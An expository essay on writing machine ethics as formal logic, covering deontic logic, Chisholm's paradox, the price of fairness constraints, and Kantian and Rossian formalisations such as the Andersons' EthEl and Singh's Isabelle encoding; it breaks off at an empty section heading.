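# Machine ethics in formal logic, and what fairness rules cost

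## What it means to derive a machine's ethics from axioms

Researchers in machine ethics, a field of artificial intelligence, try to make machines behave toward people in ethically acceptable ways. The field differs from computer ethics, which deals with how people ought to use machines. Since the early 2000s, some machine ethics researchers have used formal logic to write moral principles as axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A program then derives from these axioms which actions a robot or a decision system may take.

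Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, gave the idea its general form. They asked how anyone could know in advance that a hospital or battlefield robot would behave ethically. They proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that a program can prove permissible in a deontic logic, which has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. People choose both the logic and the ethical code, the set of moral principles and rules for the machine. The proposal is neutral about which code they choose. A hospital could even mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for dosing painkillers and a duty-based rule for mercy killing.

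A robot built this way must take only permissible actions and perform every relevant action that is obligatory for it, ties and conflicts aside. The second condition is needed because a robot that never moved would often satisfy the first. The program reasons from the ethical code, general truths (for example, that "later than" is transitive), and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. If the program reaches no verdict, the robot stops and human overseers take up the question with the help of reasoning software.

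### Leibniz and Asimov

Bringsjord and colleagues describe their work as in the spirit of Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher and mathematician. Leibniz hoped for a moral calculus so exact that two philosophers who disagreed would sit down at their abacuses and say "let us calculate". He also worked out part of the logic such a calculus would need. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he defined the obligatory as what is necessary for a perfectly virtuous man, the permitted as what is possible for him, and the forbidden as what is impossible for him. The laws that connect necessity and possibility therefore also apply to obligation and permission.

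Johns (2014), in *Leibniz and the Square*, credits Leibniz with the "invention" of deontic logic. That is generous, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) finds much the same definitions as far back as William of Ockham, and comparisons of duty with necessity in tenth-century Islamic thought. Calling Leibniz an "ancestor" also needs some care. Many of his logical papers lay unpublished in Hanover until 1903, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Influence on 19th Century Logic*, historians still dispute whether he influenced modern logic or merely anticipated it. Friedrich Adolf Trendelenburg, a nineteenth-century reader, liked the idea of an exact notation for concepts but advised against calculating with it, because the properties within a concept are related in more complicated ways than Leibniz's operations could express.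 The same worry applies to expressing "harm" in a formula.

The other ancestor is the fictional set of three laws that Isaac Asimov gave his robots in the short story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Bringsjord and colleagues use the laws as their example of a simple ethical code, but they only sketch the first, because the laws need a more expressive logic than the ones they present. Their sketch reads: for every robot, every human and every state of affairs, if the state of affairs injures the human, the robot ought to see to it that that state of affairs does not come about. This is stricter than Asimov's English, because "allow" suggests that the robot could have prevented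 the harm, and the formula contains no such condition.

In 2006, the stated reason for formalising ethics was that machines could not work directly with natural language. That reason no longer applies, because language models now act on instructions in plain English. Formalising is still useful because a program can prove theorems about a formula but not about an English sentence.

### Axioms, proofs and counter-models

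Some notation helps here. The arrow in p → q means "if p then q", ¬p means "not p", and p ∨ q means "p or q". Let w stand for "the robot withholds the painkiller" and b for "the robot breaks its code". Suppose that the overseers' code gives the axiom w → b, and that a report from the ward gives the axiom w. A derivation then takes two lines:

1. w → b, and w (the axioms)
2. b (from line 1, by modus ponens)

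A rule of inference allows one to derive a new statement from existing statements of a certain form. Modus ponens, for example, allows one to derive q from p and p → q. The rule depends only on the form of the statements, so a program can apply it without understanding what they mean. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. Logicians write Φ ⊢ p when there is a proof of the conclusion p from the axioms Φ.

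Without the axiom w, b no longer follows from w → b. On a night when the robot delivers the drug and breaks no rule, w and b are both false, but w → b is true, because logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its if-part is false. A situation like this, in which all the axioms hold and the conclusion fails, is called a counter-model, and it shows that b cannot be proved from the remaining axiom.

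Failing to prove b does not show that b is false. This matters for the 2006 proposal because a code can easily omit an action altogether. A robot allowed to do anything that can't be proved forbidden would go ahead with such an action. Bringsjord and colleagues instead require a proof that the action is permissible, so their robot holds back and asks.

### Obligatory, permitted, forbidden

Deontic logic adds operators that turn one statement into another. Op means that it ought to be the case that p, Pp that p is permitted, and Fp that p is forbidden. A logician needs only one of them as a starting point and can define the others from it:

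| Starting point | Obligatory | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Op | ¬O¬p | O¬p |
| P | ¬P¬p | Pp | ¬Pp |
| F | F¬p | ¬Fp | Fp |

An action is forbidden when there is a duty to refrain from it, and permitted otherwise. "Permitted" here covers obligatory actions as well as optional ones. A nurse who must give an injection is also permitted to give it.

The table gives meanings but, apart from the definitions, no laws. The best-known set of laws is standard deontic logic, usually shortened to SDL. It descends from a system that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951, and it has three axioms:

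- A1: every tautology, which is a formula that comes out true whatever its parts mean, such as p ∨ ¬p.
- A2: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that q holds if p does, and it ought to be that p, then it ought to be that q.
- A3: Op → ¬O¬p. If p ought to be, then it is not also the case that its opposite ought to be. Duties never conflict.

Strictly, A1, A2 and A3 are patterns, and every formula that fits one of them counts as an axiom. SDL has two rules of inference, modus ponens and necessitation. Necessitation allows the step from p to Op when p is a theorem, meaning that the logic proves p without further assumptions. Bringsjord and colleagues warn that this does not allow anyone to infer that something ought to happen merely because it does happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats necessitation largely as a technical convenience and considers it contestable, along with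 A2 and A3.

These laws imply that whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and A2 with modus ponens then gives Op → Oq. For example, if a robot ought to give a patient two pills, it ought to give the patient at least one. This consequence and the ban on conflicting duties together produce the paradoxes that have led many logicians to adopt other systems.

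The axioms deliberately leave out Op → p, which would mean that everyone always does their duty, although logicians accept the matching formula for necessity, that whatever is necessary is true. Logicians usually picture the difference with possible worlds. In the 2010 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), each world has a set of acceptable worlds, in which people honour all the obligations that hold in the original world. Something is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, permitted if it holds in at least one, and forbidden if it holds in none. The acceptable worlds serve roughly the same purpose as Leibniz's virtuous man. A ward where the robot withholds a painkiller it ought to give is a counter-model to Op → p, since the robot gives the drug in every acceptable world but not in this one. A3 still holds because every world has at least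 one acceptable world, and no world contains both p and ¬p.

### Two meanings of "axiom"

Standard deontic logic (SDL) makes only logical truths obligatory, so a robot cannot derive from it alone what to do about painkillers. Any substantive obligation has to come from further axioms, and researchers use the word "axiom" for two different things.

An axiom can be a premise about conduct, as in the 2006 proposal. "Do not harm" is written as a formula such as Fh, and a verdict on a particular action is then proved from that formula and a fact about the situation.

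In work on fairness, an axiom is more often a requirement on a procedure, such as "treat equal claims equally". Suppose a patient's claim to a scarce drug depends only on need. A hospital that hands out the drug in alphabetical order violates the requirement, because two patients in equal need may get different amounts. Giving everyone an equal share satisfies it, and so does giving shares in proportion to need. The requirement rules out one procedure but doesn't determine which of the others the hospital should use, or how much any particular patient should receive. Adding more requirements may leave only one procedure, or none.

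One can write such a requirement as a formula and use it as a premise, but it yields only conditional verdicts. For example, if one patient got two doses, then another patient with an equal claim must also get two.

The difference between using axioms as requirements and using them as premises is clearest when the axioms contradict each other. If no procedure can meet a set of requirements, the designer has nothing to build, which is hard to miss. Contradictory premises are more dangerous because in classical logic, and therefore in SDL, everything follows from a contradiction. A robot that waits for a proof that an action is permissible would find one for every action it considered, including killing the patient. Someone therefore has to check that the ethical code is consistent before relying on any proof from it.

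### Why a rule costs something

A rule takes options away. If the best option is still there afterwards, the rule costs nothing; if not, the decision-maker has to settle for the best of what remains. In symbols, let X be the set of all options, R the smaller set that the rule leaves, and v the value of an option. The cost is

max v over X − max v over R,

and it can never be negative, since everything in R was already in X.

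Specifying v requires an objective, which is whatever the decision-maker wants to maximize. Efficiency is the total that a decision achieves, most often the sum of everyone's utility. A fairness constraint is a condition that every acceptable rule must meet on how decisions or goods are distributed among people or groups. For example, a hospital with ten doses may want to relieve as many hours of pain as it can, while its board insists that two wards get five doses each. The objective is hours of pain relieved, the fairness constraint is the board's requirement, and the efficiency of a division is the total hours of relief it brings.

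Suppose a dose relieves six hours of pain in one ward and four in the other. Giving all ten doses to the first ward would relieve 60 hours, while the board's even split relieves 50. The rule therefore loses ten hours, a sixth of the greatest possible total, and that share is called the price of fairness. If a dose worked equally well in both wards, the same rule would lose nothing. The figure also depends on the choice of objective, and someone who thinks total hours of relief is the wrong thing to count will not accept that the hospital has lost anything.

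A robot that must prove an action permissible before taking it also loses any permissible action for which its program finds no proof in time, whatever rules its ethical code contains. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded that proofs in a sufficiently expressive logic would be slow. But they expected a hospital to need at most about four million formulas, and thought programs could already reason over sets of that size fast enough.

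### The case for using logic

Despite these drawbacks, Bringsjord and colleagues argue for using logic, first because of how ethics is practiced. Philosophers from Aristotle to G. E. Moore put their theories into statements and argued from one statement to another. Even a utilitarian, who needs numbers for the value of outcomes, ends with a claim about what someone ought to do. They add that logic has served computer science very well, which is true but shows little about ethics.

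Their argument from trust is the convincing one. We can become confident in a piece of software by running it on test cases or by proving that it will behave. A robot can pass every test and still do something terrible the next day if it meets a case that nobody tried. If a proof is valid, its conclusion holds in every case where its premises are true, including the untested ones.

The proof doesn't guarantee that its premises match the hospital. If the floor plan in the axioms lacks a wall that builders put up last week, the proof is still valid, but the robot may go wrong. People find out about walls by looking, so testing is still needed to check the axioms. I would still call this limited progress if the axioms were few and legible, but a list of several million formulas is neither.

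Advocates also value proofs because people can read them, though that depends on the kind of proof. Many theorem provers, the programs that search for proofs, use a method called resolution, and Bringsjord and colleagues describe its output as generally impenetrable to people. They insist instead on natural deduction, which makes suppositions and draws consequences from them, much as mathematicians do. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) make readability their main argument in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*. They hold that even verified good behaviour does not justify trust unless the machine can also explain its decisions, and that people can follow logical rules more easily than the inner workings of a statistical model. They find none of the systems built so far fully convincing.

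In Nallur, Dennis and colleagues' *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu make the stronger claim that nobody can automate ethics by machine learning alone, because ethical principles consist of statements and statistical learning cannot express them. They also argue that calling a learned system "unfair" makes no sense without a stated definition of fairness that a significant portion of professional ethicists affirm. Asking for a definition is reasonable, at least for anyone who wants to measure unfairness. But their conclusion about machine learning also assumes that a machine must be able to state a principle in order to act acceptably under it, and a critic can deny that.

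In the same paper, Vivek Nallur doubts that a machine should always stick to its principles. People sometimes break rules for the good of others, and he wants machines to be able to as well. His example is a telepresence robot in elder care, whose camera lets a relative or caregiver look in on a patient who may be in the bedroom and want privacy. Duty-based and utilitarian reasoning may disagree about whether the camera should be on, and Nallur would have the robot follow whichever principle the people immediately affected have said they prefer. The robot then stays predictable only if those people have stated their preferences and agree with one another.

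The 2006 proposal has limits that its authors admit. It does not yet cover situations in which somebody has already broken a duty, and it is useless where people cannot formulate an ethical code. For the latter cases, its authors recommend that engineers not build robots with power over life and death.

When people can formulate an ethical code, the work has a natural order. They choose a principle, then a logic that can express it, and have a program prove verdicts from it. They translate the rules and facts of a real workplace into formulas, make the running machine comply with the result, and measure what is lost by following the rules. That loss can be measured most exactly for fairness rules. Public offices have the longest record of how such rules work in practice, because they decided cases by written rule long before they had computers. Logicians offer the least help with the first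 step, choosing the principle. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's framework, for example, is meant to accept any credible ethical theory.

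## Choosing the moral principle to write down

A machine's ethical code can be a list of rules or a single general test. A list sorts actions by kind, with rules such as "do not lie", "do not harm the patient" and "help people in need". A test is a procedure for judging any proposed action, often together with the reason for it, and mentions no particular kind of action. A rule against lying then follows from the test and does not have to be added as a premise.

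A list of rules is easier to start with. Hospital staff can read each rule and object to it, and a logician can quickly turn "do not harm" into a formula. Problems arise when two rules conflict, or when a rule applies to a case nobody foresaw, such as a surgeon cutting into a willing patient. Olson (2026) adds two objections in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*. The first is that rules about actions leave out purposes, so they can't distinguish cutting pollution out of duty from cutting it for publicity. The second is that a machine that takes its list as given can't take part in an argument about whether the list is right.

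People who prefer a test hope to avoid these problems. But they have to supply the facts the test uses, and its verdicts depend heavily on those facts.

### Duties ranked from examples

In the 2000s Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built medical programs around three duties: not to harm the patient, to promote the patient's welfare, and to respect the patient's autonomy. They followed W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who argued in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. Ross left conflicts between duties to the judgement of thoughtful, well-educated people, which gave the Andersons no rule to program. So they had a program learn how to settle conflicts from cases on which they believed ethicists agreed.

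Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, go through one of the Andersons' cases. A system reminds a patient to take a drug that would make them slightly more comfortable, the patient refuses, and the system must decide whether to notify an overseer. Each option gets a score for each duty, positive for satisfying it and negative for violating it:

| Option | Avoid harm | Promote welfare | Respect autonomy |
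|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Following two bioethicists, the Andersons take not notifying to be the right answer.

The program learned from pairs like this by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It started with the rule that every action is better than every other. It then added conditions, each a minimum difference between the two actions' scores on some duty, until the rule ranked the ethicists' choice above the alternative in every example and never the reverse. In one dilemma, a health worker must decide whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change their mind. The scoring allowed 18 cases of this dilemma. The Andersons trained the program on four, and the rule it found gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14. Under this rule, a health worker should challenge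 a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do the patient any harm or badly neglect their welfare.

The Andersons put this rule into two programs. MedEthEx advises health workers, and EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and decides when to call an overseer. For EthEl, a doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The scores rise the longer the dose is delayed, until the rule favours a call.

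Staff can read and dispute a one-sentence rule, which is an advantage, and the Andersons believed that nobody had stated this one before. But the 14 correct answers show only that the program agrees with ethicists, because the ethicists' opinion was also the answer key. Hooker and Kim think the program should not aim for this agreement, because moral intuitions shift with irrelevant details of the situation and the program has nothing to learn from where ethicists disagree. They also doubt that professional intuitions are better than ordinary ones, though they admit in a footnote that the research they cite for this was about whether ethicists behave as they believe people should. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) later cited studies of the intuitions themselves, which also support this doubt.

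Another of Hooker and Kim's objections is weaker because it assumes that the Andersons' program adds up scores across people. They imagine a company that could please ten thousand investors by giving false evidence that sends an innocent manager to prison. To forbid this, they argue, the Andersons would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, while −2 would be enough with a single investor. But the rule the program learned uses thresholds instead of sums, and it never allows a challenge to a fully autonomous refusal, whatever the benefit. The objection does show how narrow the training was. Each case involved one patient, so the examples don't settle what to do when thousands of people stand to gain.

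### Kant's test as a procedure

The obvious candidate for a general test is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. Its first version, which is nearly a procedure already, requires you to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is an action together with the purpose for doing it. To apply the test, you imagine a world in which everyone acts on your maxim. The maxim fails if willing it in that world involves a contradiction, whether or not you would like other people to behave as you do.

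Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. On one reading, a maxim fails if the action would become inconceivable once everyone did it. This rules out false promises, because the practice of promising would die out, but it doesn't rule out murder, which would still be possible however common it became. Olson therefore adopts the reading that Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted that way.

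Olson builds this reading into a logic called FULL, short for Formula of the Universal Law Logic. It has operators for what an agent does, what an agent wills, what causes what, and what an agent does for which purpose. Four of its rules matter here:

- Nobody wills both a statement and its negation.
- If p implies q, anyone who wills p also wills q.
- If someone does an action for a purpose, they do the action and will the purpose.
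- If someone does an action for a purpose, the action causes the purpose to come about.

The last rule looks too strong, since people often try things that don't work. Olson defends it as a rule about rational agents, who must at least believe their action is a means to their end.

The main example is Karli, who needs money to travel and considers promising her friend Jan to repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. Her maxim is

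For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

To get the universal law, one replaces names with variables. The agent, and anyone else whom the purpose mentions, becomes "every", and people who appear only in the action become "some". With ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "there is some", the result is

∀x (Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y))).

Everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody, not necessarily to Jan. The proof also needs three facts about Karli's world:

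- B1: Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the person who hears it believes it.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The test has three steps. Suppose that Karli wills the universal law, suppose that she also wills her own maxim, and look for a contradiction. Olson's proof finds one as follows:

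1. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise (the first supposition).
2. She therefore wills a world in which someone makes a false promise (from B1).
3. She wills that nobody believes promises to repay (from B3).
4. She wills that such promises, including her own to Jan, do not get anyone travel money (from B2).
5. Karli wills her maxim (the second supposition).
6. She therefore wills that her false promise to Jan does get her travel money, because acting for a purpose implies that the action causes it.
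7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, because nobody wills both a statement and its negation.

The maxim is therefore impermissible. The proof does not assume that lying is wrong. B1, B2 and B3 are claims about how people behave, and the only moral assumption is the test.

The same method rules out murder. Karli plans to kill her rival for a job so that she will be hired and hold the job securely. But somebody else wants to be hired over Karli, and if everyone acted on her maxim, that person would murder her, so killing her rival would not secure the job. The method permits a surgeon to cut into a willing patient to save their life, because surgery would still save lives if everyone with that purpose did the same. The designer therefore doesn't have to write an exception for surgery into a rule such as "do not harm".

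Olson's last case is a maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, and nobody stays alive without help from someone else. In a world where everyone followed the maxim, Karli would be dead, and a dead person can't will anything. Olson concludes that Karli must help somebody at some time. But FULL attaches duties to maxims, so the formula for this duty, read literally, obliges her to help somebody in order to have leisure time. That is a strange reason to require, especially in a logic meant to capture acting for the right reasons.

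### What happens when one person lies

The false-promise proof is valid, but B3 is a very strong premise. Suppose one man in Karli's world, Tom, makes a false promise to repay a loan. B3 then implies that nobody believes any promise to repay, and B2 implies that no such promise gets anybody travel money.

Suppose Karli makes Jan an honest promise. If she acts on that maxim, she wills that her promise gets her the money. She also wills that it doesn't, because the rule about implications adds background facts to what she wills, as it did in lines 2 to 4. This is the same contradiction as before, so the honest promise is impermissible too. In any world that contains even one liar, the test therefore classifies everyone who borrows money for a trip as a wrongdoer, whether or not they are honest.

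The proof has another flaw that doesn't depend on Tom. Acting on a maxim implies doing the action, so when Karli wills her maxim, she wills a world that contains at least one false promise, her own. Line 4 then follows directly from B3 and B2. Since the contradiction can be derived without the universal law or B1, the Kantian part of the proof is unnecessary.

Olson concedes part of this. Promising survives the occasional broken promise, and the standard quantifiers "all" and "some" can't express that, so future versions will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Suppose B3 became the claim that people believe promises to repay only if most such promises are honest. Tom would then do no damage, and neither would Karli's own lie, so the proof would depend on the universal law again. But B1 would also have to change, because instead of one other person who wants to travel, the proof would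 need enough of them that their lies outnumbered everyone else's honest promises. In a country where people borrow for houses and rarely travel, Karli's false promise would pass the test. A Kantian would probably answer that her maxim is really about getting money, whatever she spends it on, and the verdict then depends on which description of the act the program tests.

Missing facts are also a danger. In FULL, a maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from willing it together with its universal law. If the designer forgets B3, the contradiction disappears and the false promise becomes permissible. Olson adds a default that anything not provably permissible is impermissible, but this does not help, because the false promise is provably permissible once the contradiction is gone. A robot running FULL would therefore go ahead, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues' robot holds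 back when its program lacks the facts for a proof. Also, in a logic with unrestricted quantifiers, no program can always confirm that a contradiction does not follow.

### The same test in a theorem prover

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, had already avoided the problem of the single liar. Singh wrote Kant's universal law as an axiom for the theorem prover Isabelle. This took about 100 lines of code on top of an existing library for dyadic deontic logic, in which duties depend on circumstances. A maxim consists of a circumstance, an act and a goal. For example, someone who is short of money (the circumstance) promises to repay a loan without meaning to (the act), in order to get cash easily (the goal). A maxim is effective if the goal comes about when someone adopts the maxim, and doesn't otherwise. If a maxim stops being effective once everyone adopts it, acting on it is prohibited.

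Singh assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it. This implies nothing about a world with one liar, so the assumption doesn't rule out honest promises, and the universal law is still needed to rule out lying. The assumption also doesn't cover a world in which half the population lies, but the test needs only the world in which everyone does.

With this assumption, Isabelle proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. Someone telling a joke also knowingly says something false, but the goal is to amuse people, which doesn't require them to believe the joke. A rule against uttering falsehoods would need an exception for jokes, but Singh's program distinguishes them from lies by their goal.

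In Kant's most notorious case, a murderer comes to your door and asks where his victim is. Critics have long complained that Kant's principle forbids lying to him. Korsgaard replies that the murderer hides his intentions, so the maxim is really about lying to a liar, and such a lie would still work if everyone told it. Isabelle proves that this lie is permissible, but the result is less impressive than it looks. According to a comment in Singh's code, the common-sense assumptions that represent Korsgaard's argument are too weak to generate a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them.

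Isabelle was more useful in helping Singh discover that the universal law is inconsistent if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." A program built on the unrestricted law could therefore have proved any action permissible. Singh restricted the law to well-formed maxims and used a second program to confirm that the axioms were consistent.

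Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, including that the system can prohibit natural acts such as murder and that obligations never contradict each other. Singh's version passes all eight, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the underlying logic alone passes none. Singh's result is weak evidence of faithfulness because Singh wrote the tests. People who believe that real moral dilemmas exist would also count the ban on contradictory obligations as a fault.

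Singh argues that Kant's ethics is the most natural to automate, without claiming that Kant was right. A program that judges actions by their consequences needs data about everyone they affect, and a program based on virtue would have to represent a person's character. A Kantian program examines the structure of one maxim. That is true of the formula, but the verdict on lying still depends on a prediction about a society in which everyone lies. Nobody can observe such a society, so the prediction is often harder to check than the consequences of a single action.

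### Treating people as ends

Kant's second version of the categorical imperative requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) turns this into a check on causes and effects. Its model of a situation lists the possible actions, their consequences, the goal of each action, and the people each action or consequence affects, for better or worse.

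An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. There are two definitions of treating someone as a means. On the narrow one, an action treats someone as a means if it affects them through something that helps bring about the goal. On the wide one, it does so if any of its direct consequences affects them. An action is permitted if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

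Whether an action is permitted can depend on which definition of using someone as a means is chosen. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. That one death does nothing to save the five, so on the narrow definition diverting the tram does not use the victim as a means, and it is permitted. On the wide definition it does use the victim as a means, and it is forbidden because none of the action's goals benefits him. Lindner and Bentzen leave the definition as a software setting for whoever builds the model to choose.

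The false promise case is much simpler here than in FULL. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep it forever. This goal affects Alice negatively, so the action is forbidden. The proof needs no premise about whether people in general trust each other, so Tom's lies would make no difference to the result.

The principle also forbids some harmless actions. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Everyone gains, and both utilitarianism and the doctrine of double effect, which concerns harmful side effects, would allow it. Lindner and Bentzen's program forbids it because Alice's happiness is only a means to Celia's. The gift becomes permissible if Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals. By the same reasoning, a taxi passenger must include the driver's earnings among the goals of the ride. A designer could therefore get almost any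 harmless action approved by adding everyone's benefit to the list of goals, so the check is useful only if the list matches what the machine actually pursues.

Kant's weaker duties fit less well. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks on, he isn't using her as a means, so his inaction is permitted. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a rule to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's own talents, and they openly report this as a failure.

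### Three principles together

Hooker and Kim start from the idea that every action rests on reasons, so an action plan has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". They also hold that a reason that justifies an action for one person justifies it for anyone to whom it applies. From these two ideas, rather than from a single formula of Kant's, they derive three conditions that an ethical plan must meet.

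Their generalization principle is close to Kant's universal law. Let C(a) stand for the reasons of an agent a, and A(a) for the action. The plan passes only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

Here ∧ means "and", ⇒ means that the agent takes the reasons as sufficient for the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". Suppose a shopper steals a watch because she would like one and can get away with it. Her plan fails the test because she can't rationally believe that she would still get away with it if everyone with those reasons stole watches. The shop would lock the watches behind glass. As with Singh's assumption about trust, an occasional thief would not have this effect.

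The autonomy principle forbids plans that the agent must rationally believe will interfere with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent. For example, pulling a pedestrian off a clear road violates her autonomy if she planned to cross when the road was clear. Pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed does not, because she never planned to cross in front of a car. The utilitarian principle then applies to the actions that satisfy the other two principles. It requires the agent to choose one that the agent can rationally believe produces at least as much utility as any of the others.

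These principles reverse the Andersons' verdict on the patient who refuses the drug. Hooker and Kim argue that notifying the overseer doesn't interfere with anything the patient plans to do. The patient may prefer that nobody finds out, but they don't count a preference as an action plan. Since taking the drug on time has some benefit, Hooker and Kim assume that notifying produces more utility, which makes it the better option. If notification would take away privileges that the patient plans to use, the system may notify only with the patient's informed consent.

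Hooker and Kim claim that this removes all reliance on moral intuition, but they seem to have moved the intuition into a definition. A patient who minds being reported would say that autonomy includes some control over who knows about their refusal, and the formulas can't prove the patient wrong. The definition does make the disagreement easier to find than in the Andersons' table, because anyone can see which step the patient rejects, whereas the table reduces the same dispute to a value of −2.

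Kim and colleagues (2021) pay more attention to the factual side. A plan must satisfy a formula they call a test proposition, and they want observation, including machine learning, to settle whether that formula is true. For the stolen watch, researchers might ask shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. Observation is a better source of background facts than a designer's unaided reasoning, which produced Olson's B3. But Kim and colleagues borrow only the notation of modal logic and define no deductive system, so a theorem prover couldn't derive anything until someone supplied the rules of inference.

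### Whether anyone can write morality down

All these researchers assume that a finite set of statements can capture enough of morality to guide a machine. The philosopher John McDowell rejected that assumption for human virtue. He thought that a good person sees what a situation calls for, and that no set of rules can fully capture that ability. No matter how carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes strike that person as wrong.

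Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that a feature may count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Giving someone pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Deceiving someone usually counts against an action, but in a game of bluff it may be no objection.

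Dancy's objection is stronger than the complaint that rules have exceptions. Ross's duties allow for exceptions, because a stronger duty can override a weaker one. But an overridden duty still counts against the act that violates it, which is why the Andersons could give each violation a negative score. If Dancy is right, whether the score should be positive or negative depends on the rest of the case, and nobody can say in advance how much of the rest matters. A designer can add a clause about torturers, but that clause may need its own exceptions, and only someone who already sees what matters will know which ones to add. The machine has the clauses but not that ability, so in a case its designers didn't foresee, it can reach the wrong verdict even though its proof is valid.

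A general test doesn't escape the objection, because someone still has to formulate the maxim. Olson accepts that this step probably requires moral judgement.

One answer is that people can state exceptions. To show that a rule fails, a critic must describe a case, and the description usually includes the feature that made the difference. The designer can then write that feature into the rule. For example, the rule could say that pleasure counts in an action's favour unless it is pleasure in someone's suffering. Singh treats jokes this way, with a single condition about whether the speaker's goal requires belief. Kim and colleagues add that particularists grant that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a theory based on rules need not treat every case the same way. Stating exceptions is a good answer to any particular counterexample, but it doesn't refute the claim that there will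 always be another, and the machine will act wrongly until somebody notices.

A stronger answer is that engineers don't need to codify morality. A machine that controls sedation in an intensive care unit might only be able to raise, lower or stop the sedation, or call a nurse. McDowell's argument concerns everything a good person might have to respond to in a lifetime, so it could be sound even if a page of rules were enough for that machine. The Andersons' program had to handle 18 cases, and it got them right by the ethicists' standard.

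Patients' wishes can depend on events outside the unit that the machine's rules may not anticipate. A dying woman may want less sedation tonight, even if it means more pain, because her son is flying in and she would like to be awake when he arrives. A nurse would understand this at once. The machine could stop and call the nurse, but only if it could tell that its rules didn't cover the case, and a rule for recognising such cases would have to anticipate them too.

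## Choosing a logic that can handle duties and their breach

A robot that works among people has to act sensibly after one of them has failed in a duty. Standard deontic logic (SDL) breaks down in just those situations, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. Bringsjord and colleagues retell his paradox with a surgeon called Jones. Let s stand for "Jones performs a lifesaving operation" and t for "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate". The story has four sentences:

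1. Os (Jones ought to operate)
2. O(s → t) (it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient)
3. ¬s → O¬t (if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will)
4. ¬s (he doesn't operate)

All this could easily happen in a real hospital, but SDL derives a contradiction from it:

5. Os → Ot (from 2, by A2)
6. Ot (from 1 and 5, by modus ponens)
7. O¬t (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
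8. ¬O¬t (from 6, by A3)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. A2 supplies the duty to tell the patient, and A3 bans conflicting duties, so having two opposite duties is a contradiction. One could then prove that any action is permissible.

Giving up A3 doesn't help much. Ot and O¬t could then both hold, but O(t ∧ ¬t) still follows from them in the rest of SDL. Everything follows from t ∧ ¬t, so everything becomes obligatory, which logicians call deontic explosion.

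Rewriting the sentences doesn't help either. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1. If sentence 2 becomes s → Ot, it follows from sentence 4, because sentence 4 makes its if-part false. Either rewrite makes one sentence redundant, although in English each of the four adds information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone in the field now accepts that SDL cannot express a conditional duty like the one in sentence 3.

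### The burnt letter and the gentle murder

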